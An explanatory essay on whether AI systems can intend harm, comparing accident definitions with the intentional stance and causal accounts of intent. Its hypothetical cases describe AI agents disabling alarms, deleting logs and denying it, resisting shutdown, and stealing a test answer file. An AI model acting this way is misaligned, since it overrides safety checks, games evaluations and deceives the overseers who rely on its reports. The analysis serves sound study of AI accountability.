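# Whether AI Systems Can Intend Harm in the Sense That Accident Definitions Exclude

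## What accident definitions exclude, and whose intention they mean

In safety work, an accident is an event that causes or nearly causes harm, such as a train derailment, a reactor leak or a warehouse fire. Engineers and regulators define the term because the definition affects matters such as which events an operator must report and who investigates them. Many of their definitions also require the event to be unintended or unplanned. The failure of a worn valve meets this condition, but a saboteur opening the valve may not, in which case security staff or the police handle the event.

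When machines only ran as built or broke down, nobody had to ask what a machine intended. That question is harder to avoid with AI systems, some of which now take a goal, choose their own steps towards it and look for another way when something blocks them. They can do damage in the process, as in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such a system intends the damage, a definition limited to unintended events might not cover it. This holds only if the system is capable of intention and the definition counts the system's intention. Philosophers disagree about what intention requires, but a close reading of the definitions largely answers whose intention they count.

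### Three wordings

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safety standards for the nuclear industry, defines an accident in the glossary for those standards as "any unintended event" whose consequences, or potential consequences, are "not negligible" for protection and safety (IAEA, 2022). Its examples include operating errors and equipment failures. An event can count as an accident without harming anyone, as long as it could have.

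European railways use a definition that requires actual harm. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *accident* (2017) as an "unintended event or series of events" that results in death, injury, the loss of a system or service, or damage to the environment. *Accident*, a page of definitions from many countries collected by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the same wording under EN 50129, a European standard for railway signalling. Article 3 of the European Union's railway safety law, *Directive (EU) 2016/798 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), instead defines an accident as an "unwanted or unintended sudden event", or a chain of them, with harmful consequences. Read literally, the "or" includes an event that somebody intended, as long as it was unwanted, presumably by the railway.

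The widest wording comes from *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, a set of slides by the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson, which defines an accident as "any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss". Losses range from death to a delayed product launch. Leveson includes intentional losses as well as inadvertent ones, so a single hazard analysis can cover both sabotage and error. But saboteurs plan their attacks, so this definition covers sabotage only if "unplanned" means unplanned by the people who own the plant. Elsewhere she has written "undesired or unplanned", which covers sabotage however "unplanned" is read, because the owners don't want the attack even if somebody planned it in detail.

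### Unintended by whom

Most of the definitions call an accident "unintended" without saying by whom. On the operator reading, it means unintended by the people who build, run or use the system. A bomb at a power station is then an accident as far as the station is concerned, which sounds odd but is workable. On the any-agent reading, it means unintended by anyone, so a single agent who meant the event to happen is enough to exclude it. Leveson's definition needs neither reading, because it puts no limit on causes.

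The IAEA glossary is inconsistent about whether sabotage by an outsider counts as an accident. Its entry for "event", a term for reporting and analysis, covers any occurrence "unintended by the operator" and expressly includes deliberate action by others. A note calls this definition "identical in essence" to that of an accident, so sabotage by an outsider should count as one. Yet the table after that entry reserves the heading "accidents" for unintentional causes and puts sabotage and theft in a separate column. A note on the word "incident" adds that an incident, unlike an accident, can have an intentional cause. The foreword to the 2022 edition, which is an interim one, acknowledges that terms still need reconciling, especially those of nuclear security. The mismatch most likely arose because the safety and security branches wrote their documents separately until recently.

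A few drafters do specify whose intention they mean. A glossary from Romania's interior ministry, in Fraunhofer's collection, describes an accident as something that happens independently of the victim's will. Under that definition, a machine's aims would matter only if the machine were the victim. A Venezuelan road-safety glossary excludes intentional injuries and damage without specifying whose intention. The European Union's railway directive excludes suicides from its count of rail deaths in a separate clause, which would be unnecessary if "unwanted or unintended" already excluded whatever anybody intends. This favours the operator reading, but only slightly, because legal drafters often repeat themselves to be safe.

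### Some vocabulary for intention

An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose. A worker who props open a fire door does so intentionally, but he may also be letting heat out of the building without thinking about it. The intention with which he acts is the outcome he chose the act to achieve, in his case getting the pallets through faster. People who ask what someone's intention was usually mean this outcome.

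Lawyers and philosophers distinguish outcomes by the agent's attitude towards them. Direct intent is acting in order to bring an outcome about, either as an end or as a means to one. Oblique intent is acting while almost certain that the outcome will follow, without aiming at it. The standard example is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo. He directly intends the explosion, because he needs it to collect the money. He obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, because he knows they will die but would not mind if they somehow survived. Someone who knowingly takes a serious risk of harm, but is far from certain it will follow, is reckless and does not intend the harm in either sense.

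Intention is different from intentionality, which is the philosophers' term for the property that a belief, a fear or a sentence has of being about something. A belief that it is raining has intentionality, but a person can hold it without intending anything. The two ideas are connected because an agent that intends a fire needs some state that is about fire. Anyone who denies that a machine's internal states are about anything will therefore deny that it intends anything, however purposeful it looks.

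### One fire under each definition

Suppose a firm gives a warehouse robot the task of clearing a loading bay by midnight. The smoke alarm in the bay halts all machinery whenever it sounds, and dust keeps setting it off. After the third halt, the robot cuts the alarm's power and goes back to work. An hour later, a battery charger catches fire for reasons unrelated to the robot. No alarm sounds, and the fire spreads through half the building. Nobody at the firm told the robot to disable the alarm or would have allowed it to.

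On the operator reading, this is a simple accident, because the people who built, ran and used the robot intended neither the dead alarm nor the fire. Proof that robots have intentions would not change that classification. The fire is also an accident under Leveson's definition, because the firm lost a building and did not want to. Under that definition, it would still be an accident if an arsonist had lit it.

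Whether the robot can intend things matters only on the any-agent reading. The IAEA's table counts unauthorised acts as intentional causes whether or not they are malicious. If a human worker cut the alarm to finish his shift, his act would therefore be intentional and not an accident. If the robot can intend things, it is hard to see why the same act by the robot should be classified differently. If it cannot, the dead alarm is an equipment failure and therefore an accident.

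Even then, the result depends on which event the investigator is considering. The robot, if it intends anything, intended to silence the alarm in order to clear the bay. It did not aim to cause a fire, and nothing in the story suggests that it foresaw one.

| Whose intention counts | If the event is the dead alarm | If the event is the fire |
|---|---|---|
| The people who build, run or use the robot | Accident | Accident |
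| Any agent, and the robot cannot intend | Accident | Accident |
| Any agent, and the robot can intend | Not an accident | Accident |
| No limit on causes (Leveson) | Accident, once a loss follows | Accident |

One of the eight cells changes, and that change can matter because some definitions apply "unintended" to the event, whether or not anyone intended the loss. The IAEA's definition does this and also counts potential consequences, so the dead alarm could count as an accident before anything burns. The rail standard applies the word to an event or series of events that ends in harm, which gives an investigator more room to treat the whole sequence as one event that nobody intended.

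The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, avoids the problem by applying "unintentional" to the harm rather than to the event. A briefing from NDIA, the American defence industry association, gives the standard's definition of a mishap as an event or series of events "resulting in unintentional death, injury" or other damage. Environmental damage from planned events also counts. Under this wording, the fire is still a mishap even if the robot silenced the alarm deliberately, provided that it did not intend the harm.

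The distinction between direct and oblique intent matters to that proviso. If the pallets themselves are in the way and the robot burns them because ash is quicker to sweep up, the fire is a means to its goal, and if robots can intend at all, this one directly intends the damage. Neither the IAEA's wording nor the military one would then cover the fire on the any-agent reading. Suppose instead that the robot diverts power from a battery store's cooling system to its own charger, although it forecasts that a battery fire is almost certain. The fire does nothing for its task. If this robot intends the fire, it does so only obliquely, and the definitions quoted above do not settle whether a harm that an agent foresaw but did not seek is "unintended".

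### How AI researchers took up the word

When the word "accident" came into AI safety, it already referred to the operator's intention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. The intention in question was the human designer's. The designer had a certain objective or task in mind, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, may know the right one but find that checking it often takes too many resources, or may have the right objective but train the system on poor data.

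"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot's reward depends only on moving a box across the room, and a vase of water stands in the way, it will probably knock the vase over. Amodei and colleagues class this as a negative side effect. That is accurate from the designer's point of view, but less clearly so from the robot's, since in one version of the example it knocks the vase over because it can clean faster that way. Another of their robots is rewarded when it finds no mess, so it might switch off its own vision. A person who did that would be cheating on purpose. The 2016 category of accident therefore already included behaviour that most people would call deliberate in a human being, and the definition did not depend on whether the robot meant it.

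Ten years later, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "accidental" in much the same way. The word describes harm that the designers tried to avoid, even when every component works and the system carries out its task effectively.

The LessWrong post *Proposal* recommends the word "accident" for the risk that an AI system with the wrong goals might kill everyone. It reports that listeners assumed somebody would be misusing the AI, and argues that calling this an accident risk, in the sense of an industrial accident with heavy machinery, would immediately correct them. In the post's sample conversation, the AI kills everyone to achieve a goal, but the speaker says this is not misuse because "the creators didn't intend for that result". The post warns against attributing human desires to a machine and keeps to the creators' point of view throughout. One commenter disagreed, saying that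 the scenario sounded like a war and that "the agency of our enemy" made it frightening. This is the any-agent reading, which comes naturally to someone who pictures the machine as an opponent.

The best-known objection to the word "accident" is in Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger argued that the word suggests something nobody could have predicted, and so excuses the researchers and companies who should have known better. He also objected to "misuse", because it suggests someone who wants the catastrophe, and he thought almost nobody does. He expected reckless and negligent deployment by people willing to trade some risk to the world for a large personal benefit, under competitive pressure that rewards cutting corners. He called this structural risk and compared it to climate change.

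Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments under Krueger's post that he did not see how the word "accident" absolves anybody. A man who drives with his eyes closed on a dare and crashes into an IKEA has had an accident, and everyone blames him for it. President Carter's commission on the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes thought the useful distinction was whether the people who turned on an AI that kills everyone wanted that to happen. He found that newcomers kept assuming he meant the case where they did, however often he told them otherwise.

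Byrnes is right about engineering usage. The IAEA counts operating errors as accidents, and many operating errors are somebody's fault. Everyday usage is less settled, and another commenter pointed out that people in road safety are moving away from "accident" for much the same reason Krueger gives. In that thread, Krueger also raised a question separate from the word's connotations, which was whether an outcome developers intend is one they sought or merely one that was known or predictable. He thought a known side effect is not an accident. In effect, he was counting oblique intent as intent and applying it to the humans. If a company launches a system while almost certain that it will cause a particular harm, that harm may not be "unintended" even on the operator reading. Most of what Krueger describes involves less certainty than that. People who accept some chance of disaster for profit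 are reckless, and under definitions that exclude only intended events, the results of recklessness are still accidents.

By the end the two were closer than the post's title suggests. Krueger explained that he mainly objected to treating "accident" and "misuse" as covering every case, and Byrnes agreed that they do not. Byrnes gave the example of a war in which each side's AI does what its generals ask and the two AIs together wipe out humanity, which he counted as neither accident nor misuse.

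Byrnes proposed replacing "accident" with a longer phrase, an incident not intended and desired by "the people who pressed 'run' on the AGI code". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Under this phrase only those people's intentions count, so the machine's own aims could not change the label. Krueger found the phrase very broad, but also too narrow in one respect, because it assumes that there is such a thing as "the AGI code". If several companies' systems together cause a harm, there may be no single group of people whose wishes could determine whether it was an accident.

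## The intentional stance: intention as what best predicts behaviour

On the least demanding account of intention, a machine intends something if the best way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as though it does. The account grew out of the work of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who in *Intentional Systems* (1971) asked how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. He described three approaches, which he called stances.

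The physical stance uses the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to predict what it will do. A player could in principle trace the electrical signals through the circuits until the computer printed its move, but the calculation would be hopelessly long. People mostly use this stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will do nothing. The design stance assumes that the machine will work as designed. A player who had the program could follow its instructions to the same move, but Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their programmers to predict this way. The player is left with the intentional stance, which means treating the computer like an intelligent opponent and working out which move would be rational.

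To make a prediction this way, the player first assigns the computer goals, such as checkmate, winning pieces and defence, and weighs them against each other. He then adds the constraints, which are the rules and the starting position, and the information the computer has, including any that is wrong. Last, he works out the best move given all of that and expects the computer to make it. Keith Frankish, a philosopher who builds on Dennett's work, gives a simpler case in *What are large language models doing?* (2024). An animal is dehydrated and can see a pool. An observer assumes that it wants to drink and believes there is water in the pool, and so predicts that it will go there. If it also believes that a predator is waiting at the pool, the prediction changes. The stance does not predict how fast the animal will move or by which route.

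Such predictions can fail because the observer has the goals wrong, because several moves are equally good, or because the program has a flaw. Dennett noted that when a person does something unexpected, we look for something they didn't know, or a goal that mattered more to them than we thought, before we question whether they are rational. An accident investigator could do the same. Take the warehouse robot that cut the power to a smoke alarm because the alarm kept halting its work. If its wiring plan showed the cable feeding a spare lamp, it silenced the alarm by mistake. If its information was correct, the most likely explanation is that finishing the job mattered more to it than keeping the alarm on, and under the intentional stance that means it silenced the alarm deliberately.

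### From predicting intentions to having them

In 1971, Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a chess computer gave good predictions, not that the computer really had them. Calling them "belief-analogues" instead, he said, would not change the predictions. Ten years later he went further, writing that a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). This view is called interpretationism, and Donald Davidson also held a version of it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) states it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational.

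Here, "well explained" means roughly that the hypothesis is simpler than its rivals by enough to matter, and that it predicts accurately enough across a wide range of circumstances, including ones that never arose. Gravity explains a falling apple at least as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it predicts the apple's behaviour more accurately. When a person buys coffee, though, an explanation in terms of cell biology would be vastly more complicated than "she wants coffee", and not accurate enough to make up for it.

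This definition does not mention consciousness or the system's inner workings. Still, Dennett did not think that intentions exist only in an observer's mind. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces, he describes beliefs, desires and intentions as patterns in human affairs that impose themselves "with great vigor", whatever the physical details.

### Names that nobody had used before

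Lederman and Mahowald applied interpretationism to large language models. They contrasted it with the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and intends nothing. They call this view bibliotechnism and spend the first half of their paper defending it. A photocopied page of a Shakespeare biography refers to Shakespeare because the biographer did, even if the copier ran by accident. Language models also produce new sentences, but these can get their meaning in much the same way, because the words come from human text and a model trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text.

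Newly invented names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, but it is unlikely anyone had called him Marion Starlight before, so the name probably didn't get its reference from the training text. In a second task, the model has to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and then describe it using those names, so the things named are new too.

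The library view can be right only if some person's intentions give the new name its reference. The candidates are the people who rated the model's answers during training, its developers, the user and the reader, and Lederman and Mahowald object to each. For instance, if a random process generated the same prompt, "Marion Starlight" would still seem to refer to Robespierre, although no user had intended anything. They find the reader the most promising, but a reader can also make sense of words that the wind has drawn in sand, and those words mean nothing. It is simpler to suppose that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre, which also predicts how it will answer further questions about Marion Starlight. If interpretationism is true, the success of this explanation is direct evidence that the model has intentions.

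The paper offers little experimental evidence. It gives one ChatGPT answer for the first task and assumes that models would succeed at the second. Its argument should make anyone who gives interpretationism some credence more confident that language models have intentions, but someone who is sure interpretationism is false has no reason to become more confident. Lederman and Mahowald point out that rabbits and spiders have intentions too, so they are not claiming that the models are close to human intelligence. An intention about what a name stands for is also very different from an intention to damage something.

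### One aim only

Frankish starts from the same kind of theory, chosen because it is generous to machines, but reaches a much narrower result. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and then answered less direct questions consistently, such as whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day and which town a fan called Sally should visit. He thinks nobody could have predicted those answers without assigning the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. So he grants it that belief and millions of others, although in another trial it answered Paris.

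He is much less willing to attribute desires. Under the stance, we assign a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish thinks that a language model has no needs. It doesn't have to stay alive or get along with anyone, so he sees no reason to suppose that it wants to inform or persuade people. He allows it one desire, to play what he calls the chat game, in which the only player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply in a way that would count as cooperative in human conversation. Anything else the model wants is a means to its next move. Frankish concludes that language models do not assert, advise or warn. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that tells a patient to take a fatal dose has made a bad move in the game, but it has neither lied to her nor tried to hurt her.

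This is compatible with most of what Lederman and Mahowald found, since intending "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre could be one of the means that Frankish allows. His limit applies less clearly to AI agents, which run commands and change files as well as talk. He argues that people do more than play the chat game because their words fit into a web of other behaviour, which nobody can predict without assigning them more desires. An agent that deletes a backup and then writes a report denying it has the beginnings of such a web. Frankish could object that the agent has no needs, but neither does a chess computer, and he allows it a desire to play chess because that is the simplest way to make sense of its moves. By the same reasoning, an agent with a task presumably wants to complete it, and wants the steps it takes as means to that end.

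### Thermostats and trained machines

The obvious objection is that nearly everything would have intentions by this standard. A thermostat behaves as though it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is too cold. If that were enough for intention, a thermostat that overheated a greenhouse and killed the plants would have killed them on purpose.

According to Frankish, Dennett's answer is that we should adopt the intentional stance only where it gives predictions we couldn't feasibly get from the other stances, and that we should ascribe no more detailed beliefs and desires than those predictions require. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple intentional system, but it barely qualifies, because "it switches on below 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour as well as "it wants the room to be warm" does. The thermostat also can't distinguish a room from anything else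 that might warm its sensor, so we could ascribe to it at most a belief that some unspecified thing has too much or too little of some unspecified property.

Whether language models meet this standard is disputed. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the design stance falls short for them because developers train a model until it finds a solution to a problem, rather than writing the solution into it. A commenter replied that the training process can be treated as the designer, as biologists do with evolution. An image classifier, for example, is easier to understand as something that training has shaped to sort pictures than as something with beliefs.

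A good challenge to any claim that a machine meant to do harm is to ask whether "training shaped it to do this" predicts the behaviour equally well. If it does, there is no need to mention intention. The training description should predict well when a system repeats what its training rewarded, but less well when the system finds a way round an unfamiliar obstacle. For example, "shaped to clear loading bays" gives little basis for predicting how a robot will respond to an alarm it has never encountered, while "wants the bay clear by midnight" at least supports a guess.

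The second part of Dennett's answer affects what kind of intention an investigator can claim to have found. Suppose the robot that burned pallets to clear them would burn scrap and valuable stock just as readily. We can predict its behaviour by supposing only that it wants the objects off the floor and burns them to remove them. Nothing in its behaviour supports the further claim that it wanted to cost the owner money. But it still burned the pallets on purpose, which is enough to exclude the fire from a definition that limits accidents to unintended events.

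### When two readings predict equally well

Different sets of beliefs and desires may fit the same behaviour. Frankish points out that, in his own example, ChatGPT might believe that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, or only that the sentence is a good one to use in the game. He suspects that the two readings would predict the same answers, in which case they are "notational variants", two ways of describing the same pattern.

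Most rival readings of a harmful act differ more than that in what they predict. Suppose an agent that is supposed to free up disk space deletes a company's logs, which record an error it made. It may have wanted the space, or it may have wanted to hide the error. Both readings predict the deletion, but only the second predicts that the agent will delete the logs even when the disk is half empty. An investigator who still has the system can test this.

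If two readings of a system's aims predict the same behaviour in every situation that anyone could set up, an interpretationist will say that there is no further fact about which aim the system had. If one reading includes the harm as an end or a means and the other does not, there is no clear answer to whether the harm was deliberate, and whoever applies the accident definition has to decide by convention. The role-play reading, on which a model produces a character's behaviour without holding the character's aims, creates this problem whenever it predicts the same acts as a reading on which the model does hold them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which uses the intentional stance as its working definition of belief, gives reasons to expect more trouble with language models than with people or animals. A change of context easily changes what a model seems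 to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part.

### Degrees of belief and tests of behaviour

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), a paper from the University of Cambridge, proposes asking how belief-like a system's states are instead of whether it has beliefs. The dimensions might include how far a state responds to evidence and how freely the system can reason with it. Human beliefs also vary in these ways. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't seem to work out who did it or why. A graded scale would distinguish a chess computer, whose "beliefs" concern only chess, from a language model with belief-like states on almost every subject, and both from a person.

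Accident definitions treat harm as either intended or unintended, so a graded scale of intention needs a cut-off before they can use it. The paper comes closest to offering one when it discusses deceit and manipulation. It would apply those labels only to patterns of behaviour that are stable across contexts, not to something that happened in a single conversation.

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes how to look for such patterns. Many researchers instead look for beliefs and intentions inside the model, often by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activity. Friedman and Duede think this is too coarse. A person may believe something or merely accept it for the purposes of a task, and a probe could easily give the same reading for both. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the stakes, because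 only acceptance shifts with them. Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intention. After a model writing a couplet has settled on its final word, another possible rhyme can still influence how it writes the line. The philosopher I. Williams took this as evidence against the model being committed to its choice. Friedman and Duede answer that people also keep a backup plan in mind while carrying out their first.

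They recommend observing the model's behaviour while varying its training, standing instructions, prompt, available tools and the length of the earlier conversation. The tests should be severe, meaning that a system without the trait in question would almost certainly fail them. Even then, the results may not carry over to untested contexts. They cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models for their views on matters such as banning single-use plastics and observed whether they chose disposable cutlery. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. So an aim that shows up in a fresh session may be missing after a long one, or the reverse.

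Friedman and Duede want to answer practical questions about trust and safety while leaving open whether models have mental states, and they do not defend interpretationism. But an interpretationist needs the kind of evidence they describe, because on that view having an intention is just behaving in this way across a wide range of circumstances.

### Which harms come out as deliberate

For an interpretationist, a system causes a harm deliberately if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour treats the harm as one of its ends or means. The warehouse robot silenced the alarm deliberately if it regularly disables alarms that stop its work, finds another way when the cable is out of reach, and leaves other alarms alone. It did not deliberately cause the later fire, since supposing that it wanted a fire does not help predict anything it does. The robot that burned the pallets did cause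 its fire deliberately. The robot that diverted power from the battery store is no easier to classify than before, because the best interpretation is that it expected a fire but wanted only the power.

Breakdowns and ordinary design faults remain accidents even if a definition takes the machine's own intentions into account. If a corroded relay makes a crane drop its load, the physical stance, rather than any goal of the crane's, explains the harm. If somebody sets a greenhouse thermostat too high, the design stance is enough to predict that the plants will die.

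An investigator can attribute an intention to an AI system without showing that it is conscious or finding the intention in its circuits, but the behavioural evidence has to be broad. The log of a single incident will rarely be enough, because several different aims, a false belief or a fluke could have produced the same act. The investigator needs repeated trials under varied conditions, some close to those of the incident, in which the supposed aim predicts the system's behaviour better than a simpler description would. Such trials are possible with an AI system, unlike with a human suspect, but only if the company has kept the model, its instructions and everything it had read up to the incident.

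## Causal tests: intention as the outcome on which a choice depends

Besides looking for the aims that best predict a system's behaviour, an investigator who can rerun the system can arrange for one outcome to happen anyway and see whether the system still performs the act that produced it. Suppose the warehouse robot cuts the power, which silences the smoke alarm, and then goes to the loading bay. The investigator reruns it with the alarm already unplugged. If the robot now goes to the loading bay without cutting the power, it had been cutting the power to silence the alarm. If it still cuts the power, it had some other reason, or no reason at all.

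This test rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of. On this account, an intention makes an agent's choice depend on an outcome. Neurons might do that in a person, and a trained network might do it in a robot. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, gives some animal examples. New Caledonian crows make hooks to fish out grubs, and will make them from wire if they have no sticks. A swarm of bees sends scouts to several possible nest sites and rejects the bad ones by something like a vote, although no single bee makes the decision. Ashton adds that companies can commit crimes, but concedes that this may only be because companies consist of people who intend things.

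### The first formal version

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) formulated the test mathematically in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe a situation with a causal model, which is a list of variables and equations for how each depends on the others. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and a numerical utility to each possible outcome. It chooses the act with the highest expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

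Under a simple test, an agent intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why this fails. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. If Louis gains 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's, the test correctly implies that he intended only Rufus's death. But if he gains 50 from each, he would plant the bomb to kill Sibella even if Rufus were about to die of a heart attack, and to kill Rufus even if Sibella were. The test then wrongly implies that he intended neither death.

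They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, once guaranteed, would make some other act at least as good for the agent. In the second case that set contains both deaths, so Louis intended both. In the first it contains only Rufus's death, because adding Sibella's makes no difference.

This test identifies which variables an agent meant to affect, but not which outcome the agent intended. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung means to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a second step, which requires the intended outcome to be the best for the agent among those the agent thought possible.

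The result also depends on which alternatives the investigator compares. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man can save George, save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the effort of a rescue, so saving George scores 9 and saving the other two scores 8.5. He intended only to save George if the alternative is doing nothing, but he also intended to spare his shoes if the alternative is saving Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the comparison should often include whatever society regards as the moral choice. For an AI agent, that would mean comparing its act with what a well-behaved agent would have done, as well as with doing nothing.

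### Side effects and later acts

On this definition, no side effect is ever intended. In a companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton discusses the man who bombs his own plane for the insurance. He gains 100 from the payout or 1 from going shopping instead, and he loses something if the passengers die. If he could have the payout either way, he would go shopping and get 101 with no deaths, so he intended the payout. If the passengers were going to die whatever he did, he would still plant the bomb, preferring 100 to 1, so he did not directly intend their deaths.

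Courts would not excuse the bomb's owner, so Ashton adds a definition of oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if, by its own estimate, the act will almost certainly cause it, or will almost certainly cause it if the plan succeeds. The second condition covers unreliable bombs. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, the passengers will probably survive, but they will almost certainly die if the plan succeeds, so the owner obliquely intends their deaths. An investigator applying this definition needs to know what the agent expected, but not a full account of what it valued.

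Ashton's main paper takes its definitions from criminal law, mostly English and American. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its act could cause the result, and aimed at it. The result need not be likely. An assassin who shoots from so far away that he expects to miss still intends the death if he hits. Any step the agent had to bring about to reach its goal also counts as directly intended.

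The weak point is how Ashton establishes the aim. When the aim is not otherwise clear, Ashton infers it if the agent had another option that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. This seems right for somebody who fires a loaded gun at another person's head. Read literally, the rule would also mean that a commuter who drives when the train would be safer directly intends his own crash. The plane owner's side effect would be directly intended too, which erases the distinction that Ashton's other definition is meant to preserve. Ashton asks for care with this rule, but the safeguard only protects agents that had no safer option.

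Ashton also defines ulterior intent, which is an intention now to do something later. An agent has it if it can foresee a situation in which it would intend the result and is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. An AI system that has stopped learning arguably has such a commitment, because its policy (its rule for choosing an act in each situation) is fixed. So a robot that can foresee alarms, and whose policy is to disable any that stop its work, may have intended to do so from the day the firm switched it on.

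### The repaired definition

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, kept Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's first step and replaced the second, which they thought gave wrong answers. Their example is an algorithm that recommends videos and earns utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the algorithm more utility than any other outcome, although the algorithm cannot make anybody fall asleep. Because the second step picks out the best possible outcome, it wrongly implies that the algorithm intends the viewing that happens while the user sleeps and does not intend the ordinary viewing for which it chose the videos.

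In Ward and colleagues' informal definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another act would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

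An agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot fetching coffee needs to get beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. If any of these steps were guaranteed to happen anyway, the robot could skip it, so it intends each of them. If a worker were injured while reaching for the off switch, the robot would have intended the resistance that caused the injury, even if it did not intend the injury.

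The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, a diagram of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. Some variables are the agent's decisions, some are utilities, and the rest are chance variables that describe the world. An equation determines the value of each utility and chance variable from its direct causes and a random input. A setting assigns a value to every random input.

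Suppose that the agent followed policy π. It intentionally caused the outcomes O in a particular setting if there is a set of outcomes Y that includes O, a set of settings W that includes that one, and an alternative policy π̂, such that:

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂, with Y fixed in the settings W at the values π gives it

No smaller Y or W may satisfy the inequality. The left side is what the agent expected from the policy it followed. The right side is what it would have expected from the alternative if the same outcomes had come about anyway. When the right side is at least as large, bringing about Y was the agent's reason for choosing π over π̂. (Strictly, each outcome in Y has its own set of settings.)

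The settings account for luck. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who sends signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. In some settings the signal never arrives and a submarine enters a minefield by chance. The spy wanted this outcome but did not intentionally cause it.

The diagram can rule out an intention without any numbers. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that outcome, to something it values. No path runs from Alice's car to Bob's insurance money. A path shows only that an intention is possible, so an investigator who finds one still has to make the comparison.

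### An example with numbers

An AI agent earns 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing. It passes with probability 0.1 if it works honestly and 0.9 if it takes the answer file from a server, but taking the file crashes the server. The agent takes the file because doing so makes it more likely to pass.

If the agent were guaranteed to have the file even when it worked honestly, honest work would also pass with probability 0.9. The two acts would then be equally good, so the agent intended to get the file. If the crash were guaranteed instead, honest work would still pass with probability 0.1 rather than 0.9, so the agent did not intend the crash. Guaranteeing both outcomes would also make the acts equally good, but guaranteeing the file is enough, so the crash is not in the smallest set of outcomes that makes them equal.

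The answer changes if the file is locked and only a crash exposes it. Guaranteeing the crash then also gives the honest agent the file, and its chance rises to 0.9. In this case the agent intended the crash, although the server suffers the same damage. The answer depends on whether the damage is a step toward the agent's score.

Under the full definition, whether an agent intended an outcome can, oddly, depend on facts it could not have known. Suppose the test comes in ten equally likely versions. The file contains the right answers for versions one to nine, and honest work passes only version one. The smallest set of settings that makes the two acts equal is versions two to nine. If the agent draws version ten, it takes the file and fails, and under the definition, read literally, it did not intentionally obtain the file that time. Yet it could not have known which version it had, and it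 took the file for the same reason as always. An investigator who wants to know why the agent acted would do better with the simpler definition, which has no settings.

### From utilities to behaviour

The definition so far is subjective, because the diagram represents the world as the agent believes it to be. Louis, on his way to murder his uncle, might run over a pedestrian who turns out to be that uncle. He did not intend to kill his uncle that way, because in his model they were two different people. Because investigators can rarely read an AI system's beliefs or utilities directly, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural definition, in which the diagram represents the world as it is. The system intended an outcome if holding that outcome fixed makes it change its policy, again using the smallest set of outcomes that has this effect.

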